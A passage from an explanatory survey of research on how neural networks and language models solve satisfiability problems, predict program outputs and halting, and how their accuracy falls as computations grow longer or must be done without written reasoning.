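| Recursive network, one run | 83.6% | 48.0% |
| Recursive network, best of 64 noisy runs | 90.9% | 67.8% |
| Recursive network that fixes variables as it goes | 95.6% | 72.9% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% |

The last two methods are classical and involve no learning. Simulated annealing tries flipping variables at random and becomes gradually less likely to accept flips that make more clauses fail. Focused Metropolis search picks a failing clause and tries flipping one of its variables. The comparison slightly favors Focused Metropolis search, because a formula counted as satisfiable only if one of the algorithms had solved it, and very long runs of this search had identified most of the satisfiable formulas. But that can't explain its lead of more than 20 percentage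 points over the best network on 4-SAT.

The networks ran for two rounds per variable, since a small fixed number of rounds gave much worse results. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT took 134, compared with 1.8 for focused Metropolis search. The benchmark also estimates the highest ratio of clauses to variables at which each method would still solve typical, very large formulas. For 3-SAT, the estimates are about 3.8 for NeuroSAT, 4.1 for QuerySAT and 4.2 for focused Metropolis search. For 4-SAT, they are at most 8.1, 9.1 and 9.8, respectively.

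The recursive network has 65,000 parameters, compared with 430,000 for NeuroSAT. It repeats the same calculation many times, but training keeps track of only the last part of each run, which saves memory and makes long runs practical. After training on 3-SAT formulas with 40 to 200 variables, it solved 18% of the satisfiable formulas with 200 to 300 variables in a single run. NeuroSAT solved 11%. Adding random noise and choosing the best of 64 runs raised the recursive network's share to 45%.

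The network chooses among the runs using a learned score that estimates how likely its current answer is to be correct. This score can fail on larger problems. In an experiment with mazes larger than those in training, choosing the noisy run with the highest score gave worse results than a single run without noise. For satisfiability, checking the clauses directly is quick and always right. The version that fixes variables as it goes makes this check, so it never returns a wrong assignment. If it runs out of time, the formula could still be satisfiable, as it could after a no from NeuroSAT.

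### Formulas that training cannot separate

Some pairs of formulas get the same output from a network like NeuroSAT whatever its training. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give a small example with three variables:

- a equals c, a differs from b, and b differs from c
- a equals c, a differs from b, and b equals c

Setting a and c to true and b to false satisfies the first formula. The second is unsatisfiable because a and b would have to be both equal and different. "a equals c" can be written as the clauses (a or not c) and (not a or c), and "a differs from b" as (a or b) and (not a or not b). Each formula therefore has six clauses of two literals, and every literal appears in exactly two clauses.

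The network starts all literals with the same vector, so every clause receives two identical messages and all clauses continue to share one vector. Every literal then receives two identical messages from its clauses and one from its negation, which has the same vector, so all literals continue to share one vector too. This holds for both formulas after any number of rounds, so the network must give both formulas the same probability.

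Larger formulas have the same problem. Peltonen and Wattenhofer consider formulas in which every clause has three literals and every literal appears in three clauses. Deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is NP-complete, yet the network can't distinguish between any two with the same number of variables. At best, it can give each formula the base rate of satisfiability for its size.

More elaborate networks keep a vector for every pair of nodes, or every group of k nodes, and can distinguish more graphs. But Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that for every k there are two 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that networks using groups of k nodes can't tell apart. The number of variables in these formulas grows only in proportion to k.

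The construction relies on parity. The formula asks whether the edges of a graph can be directed so that each node has an even number of outgoing edges. In a triangle this is impossible, because each of the three edges leaves exactly one node, and three even numbers can't add up to three. If one edge counts as outgoing at both ends, the total becomes four, and pointing the other two edges at the third node gives a solution. In larger graphs of a suitable kind, one can't detect the altered edge from any small part of the formula, because the contradiction involves all the edges together. Fixing the values of some variables doesn't necessarily help either, even if the number of fixed variables grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

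This limit is separate from NP-completeness. Satisfiability is still NP-complete for formulas whose graphs can be drawn without crossing edges. A network using groups of four nodes can in principle tell all of these formulas apart, but that isn't enough to determine which ones are satisfiable.

To find out how much the limit matters in practice, Peltonen and Wattenhofer took satisfiable formulas and required all literals that a basic message-passing network can't distinguish to have the same value. If this makes a formula unsatisfiable, no such network can output a satisfying assignment for it. All the random 3-SAT formulas they tested, some with about 5,000 variables, remained satisfiable, and three rounds of message passing usually distinguished enough literals for this. The networks' poor results on large random formulas must therefore have another cause.

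By contrast, only 234 of the 448 formulas from the international SAT competitions remained satisfiable. Of the 69 families, 38 included at least one failure, and 28 of the 35 scheduling problems failed. Industrial and specially constructed formulas often contain interchangeable parts, and a solution may have to give different values to two variables that look identical. Adding random noise, as Salvatori and colleagues do, can make such variables distinguishable.

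The test applies only to finding assignments. The formula "a differs from b" fails it because the network can't give a and b different values. A network could still learn to classify the formula as satisfiable.

### Language models

A language model receives the formula as text and can write out its reasoning before it answers. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested several models on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables, using 320 formulas at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5 clauses per variable. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the ratio, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero at 5 and above. Only GPT-5 gave that answer steadily less often as the ratio rose, but the decline was later and more gradual than the decline in the share of formulas that were satisfiable.

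Zhang and colleagues then used pairs of formulas, as Selsam and colleagues had. They collected unsatisfiable formulas with ratios between 3.5 and 4, where most random formulas are satisfiable, and made each one satisfiable with a single edit. A model scored only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly. Tossing a coin for each formula would succeed on 25% of pairs, and always answering "satisfiable" would succeed on none. A rule based on statistics would also score close to zero, because the two formulas in a pair are nearly identical.

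With 25 variables, GPT-5 got both formulas right in 79% of pairs, so it must have worked through the clauses to some extent. Models not designed for extended reasoning mostly scored below 20%. GPT-5's score fell to 35% with 50 variables, in a run where only about a fifth of the queries finished before the time limit. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in the study, so current models may do considerably better.

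The wording of the problem also mattered. Zhang and colleagues translated the same formulas into questions about whether a limited number of nodes can touch every edge of a graph. Each translated question has the same answer as the original formula, so a coherent reasoner would give both versions the same credence. But with 25 variables, GPT-5's score dropped from 79% on the original formulas to about 27% on the translated questions.

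## How well do learned models predict what a program will output?

Language models can predict the outputs of short programs very accurately if they write out intermediate steps first, but they do much worse when they have to answer immediately. Random guessing almost never works because a program can print any number, string or list, whereas a random guess about whether a threshold formula is satisfiable is right half the time.

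Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trace the early history in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*. In 2014, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained recurrent networks on short artificial programs and their results. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained a language model to write the values of the variables after every executed line before giving the result. This record, which they called a scratchpad, made the model's predictions more accurate. Newer models do something similar when they write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer.

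For the earlier program, which starts with n = 27 and counts the steps until n reaches 1, a model that answers "111" at once has either memorised the answer or found a shortcut. A model with a scratchpad can write 27, 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on until it reaches 1. This is closer to running the program than to predicting its output, and the only uncertainty left is whether the model has made a mistake.

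Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested both approaches on this program with nine starting values. A model trained to predict the result directly was right for the four smallest, up to 18, and wrong for the other five. A model trained to update the variables one line at a time was right for eight of the nine. The largest value, 3,038, required 619 correct predictions in a row. On a program that simulates a binary counter, the line-by-line model once got 14,055 steps right in a row.

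### CRUXEval

Much of this research uses *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. Gu and colleagues had a language model write 102,000 functions around common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They kept only short functions that need no difficult arithmetic, finish within two seconds and raise no errors, then picked 800 of these at random. They believe a good programmer could work out each output in about a minute without taking notes. Python runs the functions almost instantly, so predicting their outputs saves no time, but the predictions are easy to check.

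One of the functions extends the list [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] by appending its fourth-last element, then its third-last, second-last and last, counting from the end of the updated list each time. The first step appends 6. The list now has six elements, so the third-last is 3. The last two steps both append 6, and the result is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is the result of taking all four elements from the original list. The error seems to come from not keeping track of the growing list, rather than from misreading the function.

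GPT-4 was right on 63% of the functions when it answered directly and on 81% when it wrote a chain of thought. Two years after the functions and their outputs were made public, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) reported in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached 99%. Hasanov, Hassan and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Path Not Taken* that tests of this kind are prone to contamination, meaning the questions and answers may have been in a model's training data.

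### Training on execution traces

An execution trace lists each line that a program executes and the values of its variables after that line. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues collected traces from more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Before this training, the model predicted 38% of CRUXEval outputs correctly. Training it to give the output directly raised this to 49%, and training it to write the trace first raised it to 79%. For about 3% of the functions, the model gave the right output despite an error in its trace.

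Meta included traces in the training data of a larger model, the Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025). The model can write a full trace or give the result without one. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a Meta experiment with a smaller version, in which adding Python traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 45% to 74%. The model's success rate at repairing real software stayed at about 18%.

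*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the full model's mistakes. The model got 85% of CRUXEval outputs right when it wrote a trace line by line. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and the same characters can fall into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. For example, the separator "-." is a single token by itself, but that token doesn't occur when "a-.-.b" is split into tokens, so the model fails to find the separator there.

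To check that strings were the problem, Rahmani tested chains of five operations with no loops or branches. The model was right on all 70 chains that used other data, such as numbers, lists and sets, but on only 25% of those that used strings. On long runs of a different program, most errors began when the model wrote the wrong next command. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, the model usually updated the variables correctly.

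Training can also improve predictions that skip the intermediate steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes a version of the Code World Model trained to jump to a chosen point in a program, as programmers do with a debugger. When it jumped directly to the end of the function, it predicted 78% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, compared with 58% for the original model in a single step. When the prompt also included the line at which the function returns, accuracy was 83%, nearly as high as Rahmani found for full traces. A model can therefore learn to predict the outputs of functions this short almost as accurately as it can by tracing each step. Its accuracy fell as the jumps got longer.

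### Turning reasoning off

Many current models write a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and users can often reduce it or turn it off. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, uses this setting to compare the two ways of predicting on larger programs. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each case has two inputs, one of which makes the program run longer. The models could not execute any code.

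| Model | Shorter run, with reasoning | Shorter run, without | Longer run, with reasoning | Longer run, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 46% | 77% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 19% | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82% | 12% | 44% | 13% |

GPT-5.6 Sol may have reasoned a little even in the "without" columns, because its lowest setting in this test was "minimal" rather than "none". Even so, on the shorter runs it was only half as accurate as with full reasoning.

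The models also had to predict the values of several variables just after the main loop of the longer run. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 got almost none of these right, although they correctly predicted about one in seven final outputs. Some final outputs may be short enough to guess, but guessing the values of several variables at once is much harder. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the variables' values correctly 64% of the time.

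Thirty of the cases come from one routine in NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with full reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and every other model got all of them wrong. One routine can't represent all library code, but this result suggests that high scores on contest programs may not carry over to ordinary software.

A separate small experiment tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol predicts outputs better when given a shortcut, meaning a correct general fact about the program, such as a recurrence that its loop follows. On 12 difficult programs with three attempts each, the model was right 26 times out of 36 with the shortcut and 24 times without it, a difference too small to mean much.

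### New inputs for familiar programs

A model that can work out what a function does should be able to predict its output for other inputs. Spiess and colleagues randomly altered the CRUXEval inputs while keeping their types, so a string remained a string, and ran the functions to get the new outputs. They tested 14 models on the 684 programs for which they could produce ten altered inputs. The last column of the table shows the share of programs for which a model predicted every output correctly.

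| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with every output right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3% | 65.1% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.9% | 62.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 33.8% | 11.8% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points on the altered inputs, while no other model's fell by more than three. Across the original and altered inputs together, it predicted 81% of the outputs correctly. If its errors were independent of the program, it would get all 11 outputs right for only about 0.81^11, or 10%, of the programs. It did so for 56%, which shows that its errors are concentrated in certain programs. A correct prediction for one input therefore makes a correct prediction for another input to the same program more likely.

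Spiess and colleagues were surprised that the much smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2, and they suggest that compressing a model may make it less prone to overfitting. Another explanation is that GPT-5.2 probably had to predict the outputs without reasoning first. They used each model's default settings, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives that model's default reasoning effort as "none". Their prompt also told the models to output only the answer. If GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro reasoned by default, they had an easier task.

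On this reading, 80% on new inputs is a good result, and the 99% on the original ones needs explaining. Spiess and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the original inputs but renamed the variables, rewrote the code without changing what it does, or reworded the prompt. Its accuracy was 76% in each case, so it reached 99% only when the prompt, the program and the input all matched the published version. This pattern strongly suggests that GPT-5.2 had memorised many of the answers, though Spiess and colleagues did not test for this directly. The reworded prompt also mentioned errors, which led GPT-5.2 to wrongly predict an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

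Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, stayed at 96% on the rewritten code and 98% with renamed variables. It scored 99% on the altered inputs, which memorised answers can't explain because Spiess and colleagues had newly generated those inputs.

Some altered inputs make a program crash. Python then raises an exception, which is an error with a name and a message, such as "list index out of range". Spiess and colleagues collected 834 of these cases. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 predicted the right exception in 15% of them, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. Most of the failures came from the prompt, which asks for an output value and never mentions exceptions, suggesting that the program returns something. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction to report exceptions, with one example, the figures rose to 81%, 98% and 88% respectively.

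Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each run, meaning the conditions Python checks in loops. Each pass through a loop with one "if" condition counts as two decisions, whether to continue the loop and whether the "if" condition holds. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27, but Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not fall as the number of decisions rose.

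### When "+" means minus

A model can rely on the usual meaning of "+" even when a program is new to it. Changing the language's rules can show whether the model follows the rules it is given or the meanings it learned in training. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Their test, PLSemanticsBench, uses a small language similar to C, and the prompt includes a complete set of formal rules for how programs in that language run.

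In one version, pairs of operators trade meanings. The symbol "+" now means subtraction and "-" means addition, "<" means "greater than" and ">" means "less than". Take this program:

```
n = 1;
while (n > 5) {
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

Under the stated rules, the loop adds 1 to n as long as n is less than 5, so n rises from 1 to 5 and the program ends. Someone who reads the symbols in the usual way will see that 1 is not greater than 5, skip the loop and answer 1. Someone who remembers the new meaning of ">" but forgets that of "-" will conclude that n keeps falling and the program never ends.

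Another version replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which is unlikely to have appeared often in most models' training data. The rewritten programs still do the same computations, so a model that followed the rules would do equally well on all three versions. The table shows how often four models correctly predicted the final values of all the variables.

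| Programs | Model | Usual symbols | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| Written by people | o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| Written by people | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Written by people | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Randomly generated | QwQ 32B | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| Randomly generated | GPT-5 mini | 55% | 17% | 23% |
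| Randomly generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 39% | 47% |

On the programs written by people, which have a median length of 19 lines, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols reduced accuracy far more than introducing unfamiliar symbols. Most models can evidently learn a new symbol from its definition but have trouble ignoring the usual meaning of an old one. Most could interpret the notation, since they almost always matched each formal rule to its English description in a preliminary test. The style of the rules also mattered. QwQ's accuracy on the swapped programs rose from 7% to 71% with a less detailed set of rules for the same language.

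Even when GPT-4o mini wrote out its steps, it ran programs with swapped symbol meanings by the usual rules. With a chain of thought, its accuracy on the human-written programs rose from 24% to 65% when the symbols had their usual meanings, but fell from 6% to 3% when the meanings were swapped.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the new rules almost perfectly on the short programs, so not all language models have this limit. It did much worse on the randomly generated programs, which have a median length of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and conditions. The swap lowered its score on those programs by 30 percentage points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

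Predicting all the final values requires many correct steps, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tried a task with a much shorter answer in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. In this task, called PrEx, a model has to say whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error, and if there is an error, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each, with one of these errors per copy:

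- division by zero
- taking a remainder after division by zero
- using a variable that doesn't exist
- a "break" command outside any loop
- a "continue" command outside any loop

Marinov and colleagues tested only open models. The three best were right on 97% to 99% of the human-written programs with the usual symbols, and on 71% to 81% when the symbols' meanings were swapped. Of the five errors, the swap directly changes only how division by zero is written, from 3045 / 0 to 3045 * 0. A model that ignored the new rules would miss that error, which is one case in six, and could still score 83%. The best models scored no higher, so they may have made little use of the new rules. The models were also worse at detecting division by zero after the swap.

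In this task, unlike in PLSemanticsBench, most of the models found unfamiliar symbols harder than swapped ones. Their accuracy fell most on misplaced "break" and "continue" commands, which are easy to spot only if one recognises the word. The scoring was also strict. In one five-line program, a model correctly identified the remainder after division by zero but was marked wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

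### Will the program ever stop?

Spiess and colleagues collected crashes and failures, including 36 inputs that make a function loop forever and never return an output. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 64% of these infinite loops, GPT-5 Nano 28% and GPT-5.2 none.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt. As with NP-completeness, this doesn't prevent correct answers about many individual programs. Running a program can show that it halts, but showing that it never will requires a proof, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

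In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether C programs halt on every possible input. The 2,328 programs came from a 2025 competition for verification tools, which try to prove facts about programs, and 65.6% of them halt on every input. The results are F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for perfect answers. Always answering "halts" would score 0.79 for the programs that halt and 0 for the others. GPT-5 scored 0.98 and 0.97, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

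When a model answered that a program can run forever, it also had to give a proof, a cycle of program states that can repeat forever, which a verification tool then checked. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for only 41% of its correct answers of this kind. Similarly, the neural networks in the previous section could often tell that a formula was satisfiable without finding an assignment. The format of the proof may be part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a valid proof in 80% of attempts, but it could state exactly which inputs make the program run forever in 87%. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares of variables, this fell to 77%.

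The competition's scoring rewards caution. A correct "halts" earns 2 points and a wrong one costs 32, while "unknown" scores 0. If p is the probability that the program halts, answering "halts" is worthwhile only if

2p > 32(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 94%. The threshold for answering "runs forever" is the same if the proof is sure to be valid, because a correct answer then earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 16.

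Sultan and colleagues had each model answer ten times and counted the result as "unknown" unless all ten answers agreed. GPT-5's answers disagreed for only 3% of the programs, compared with 23% for Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model. Counting disagreements as "unknown" raised Qwen3's score from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them behind only the winning tool, PROTON, but the models were not held to the competition's limit of 15 minutes of processor time per program. Scores fell as programs got longer, and most of GPT-5's errors were on programs that run several threads at once, whose steps can interleave in many orders.

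## How does accuracy fall as the computation gets longer?

A language model that predicts a program's output by tracing it usually has to get every step right. In the simplest account of this, each step is correct with the same probability p, errors are independent, and the model never repairs them. The probability of getting n steps right is then

p^n

If p is 0.99 and n is 196, this is about 14%. If p is 0.95, it is about 1 in 23,000.

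Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s:

n = ln s / ln p

For s = ½, this gives 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, makes the feasible run ten times as long. A model that makes one error in about 20,000 steps would have about a 50% chance of completing the binary-counter trace in the previous section, which has 14,055 correct steps in a row.

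### Models that see their own errors

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 14, "chair" is −60 and "river" is 25, the correct totals after the three turns are 14, −46 and −21.

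The models had to state each total without writing anything else. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the runs went on, so p was not constant.

The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. Models made more errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and this effect was no weaker in larger models. This is probably because language models are trained to continue a text plausibly, and a text full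 of mistakes is likely to contain more of them later.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Their reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers.

The model's behavior after its first error may hardly affect whether the final total is exactly right, because one error is usually enough to make it wrong. But that behavior can bias estimates of p based on the accuracy of late steps. Most runs already contain errors by then, so accuracy on those steps is lower than it would be in a run with no errors so far.

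Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once and asked only for the final sum. Without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 added up to 2,176 numbers and got the right sum at least 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. If p were constant, GPT-5's result would correspond to one error in about 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, so current ones may get further.

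### Longer procedures and more distant values

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models 55,000 arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. The researchers listed all the steps in the prompt and asked the model to show its work. On average, the models got 63% of the 5-step procedures right and 20% of the 95-step ones.

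This is a steep decline, but much less steep than p^n implies. Accuracy of 63% at 5 steps corresponds to a p of 0.912, which would give a success rate of about 1 in 6,500 at 95 steps. The formula fails here partly because the average combines very different cases. Two of the models were almost always wrong at every length, and accuracy was 35 percentage points higher on procedures that only add or only subtract than on those that only multiply or only divide. Suppose p is 99.9% in half of the runs and 80% in the other half. Then 66% of runs succeed at 5 steps and 45% at 95, because nearly all the successful runs at 95 steps come from the half with the higher p. Fitting a single p to the 66% would give 0.04% at 95 steps.

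Ten of the models usually showed their intermediate results, so Panda and colleagues could find the first wrong step. On average, 89% of the steps came before the first error in the 5-step procedures, and 28% in the 95-step procedures. A constant p of about 0.961 would give 89% and 25%. The simple formula fits these models' steps fairly well, although an average over ten models can't show that p is constant for any one of them.

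Besides making calculation errors, models sometimes give no readable answer or lose track of the procedure. The share of outputs with no readable answer rose by 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, which is more than half of the overall decline in accuracy. Among the first wrong steps, the share caused by losing track of the procedure, such as using the wrong value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36%. Accuracy fell from 60% to 34% even in procedures where every value stayed below 100, so large numbers don't explain the decline.

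Panda and colleagues also varied how far back a step's values can come from. In the easiest version, each step uses the value just before it. Allowing values from up to seven steps earlier lowered average accuracy by another 24 percentage points. Difficulty therefore depends on more than the number of steps, and two programs with equally long traces may warrant quite different credences. The study included models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters, but none of the leading commercial ones.

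### Why a single pass has limited depth

A model that writes out its steps can still fail because errors accumulate. A model that answers immediately is also limited in how many steps it can compute in sequence. Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that send their input through a fixed stack of layers. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer processes the whole text in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel work but hardly any sequential steps.

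The number of steps that a computation must do one after another is its serial depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on it for the Gemma 3 models by counting elementary operations such as additions and multiplications. A network can add up many numbers in pairs, so a sum over T tokens takes only log₂ T rounds. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the bound on one forward pass is

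11,322 + 20 log₂ T

This comes to 11,662 steps for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20. The bound rules out computations that need more steps, but doesn't imply that the model can use every step it allows effectively.

Researchers seeking a general theory compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input is. The circuit may get wider as the input grows, but no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Its gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (whether more than half of their inputs are true), and each gate can read any number of inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one forward pass,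 under standard assumptions about the precision of its numbers.

TC0 includes counting, sorting, multiplying and adding up a long list. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, one pass is therefore enough for the sums they tested. The models failed beyond six numbers because of what they had learned, so their failure doesn't prove that the architecture can't add longer lists.

A harder problem is to find the combined effect of n rearrangements of five objects, applied in order, where each is one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Counting how often each one occurs isn't enough, because the order can affect the result. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. That claim is equivalent to the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length.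 Logarithmic depth is enough for the problem, because a circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for a list of 128.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem "inherently serial" if circuits can't solve it even when their depth grows as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Its examples include Rule 110, in which every cell in a row repeatedly updates its state according to eight simple rules. Finding the state of one cell after many updates seems to require working through them in order. This too depends on an unproved assumption, namely that some problems with fast step-by-step algorithms have no fast parallel ones.

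Like NP-completeness, these limits still allow shortcuts in many individual cases. An approximate answer may also need less depth. If satisfiability has no fast algorithm, as most researchers believe, the total amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than having to do it in sequence.

Writing out steps lifts the limit on serial depth because each token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next forward pass. A chain of n tokens gives n passes in sequence, so serial depth can grow with the problem. A scratchpad therefore lets a model do work it could not have done without one.

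He and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained on the rearrangement problem. Models that wrote the running result after each item were right every time on lists of up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced those results with filler before the model answered, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as random guessing (1.7%). Models trained to answer without writing anything could handle lists of about 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Adding layers lets a model handle longer lists in a single pass, but any fixed number of layers will fail on lists that are long enough.

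### One long chain or many short ones

A model could also spend its extra computation on many short attempts and take a majority vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that for some problems this can't replace a long chain of thought. In their problem, the model must say which of two target nodes in a graph is connected to a starting node. Exactly one is, so guessing is right half the time.

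Their theorem compares two ways of using a transformer on graphs with n nodes:

- With one chain whose length may grow as some fixed power of n, a transformer can solve every case. It can write down the nodes it has visited and search outward from the start.
- With chains of a fixed length, a majority vote does no better than guessing on large graphs, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of n.

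The second part follows from the definition of TC0. Each short chain takes a fixed number of passes, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce it. One more layer of majority gates can count the votes, so the whole procedure is still in TC0. The proof assumes that TC0 doesn't contain every problem in L, the class of problems that can be solved with only enough memory to track a few positions in the input. This is another conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

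The theorem doesn't cover chains of intermediate length, so Mirtaheri and colleagues studied them using an idealised reasoner that can look up the neighbours of one node at a time. If the graph consists of two separate paths of length L, with the start and the targets at their ends, L − 1 lookups always suffice. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the reasoner is right exactly half the time. On graphs with many forks, slightly shorter chains can require exponentially more attempts. Similarly, in experiments with a small transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, offsetting a small cut in chain length required a large increase in the number of chains over part of the range.

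### How far models get without writing

In practice, language models that answer immediately can manage only a few steps when each depends on the one before. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models star-shaped graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The model had to name the first node on the path to a given end point, which it could work out only by following the path.

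With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 did better than chance on paths of up to seven steps. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B learned to follow five steps, and a small transformer trained from scratch learned three. The criterion for success was lenient, because any accuracy clearly above chance counted.

The obstacle seems to be learning the method. Models trained on five-step paths could follow up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Such training gives no credit for partly correct work, so a model has to discover the whole method at once. When the models could write out the path, 20 training updates were enough for them to solve 20-step paths. In earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues, small transformers trained on short and long paths together learned to follow at least 15 steps.

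*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares direct answers with answers given after written reasoning on ordinary test questions. The table shows Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, sorted by the number of calculations in the standard solution.

| Calculations needed | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
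| 2–3 | 54% | 95% |
| 4–6 | 18% | 92% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 93% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, so its 7% is one correct answer. But the same pattern appeared on harder mathematics questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 15% without written steps and from 88% to 83% with them. Kurtulush estimated the number of steps for those questions crudely, from the number of equations. Written steps helped about as much when the names and numbers in the school problems were replaced, so memorised answers don't explain the benefit.

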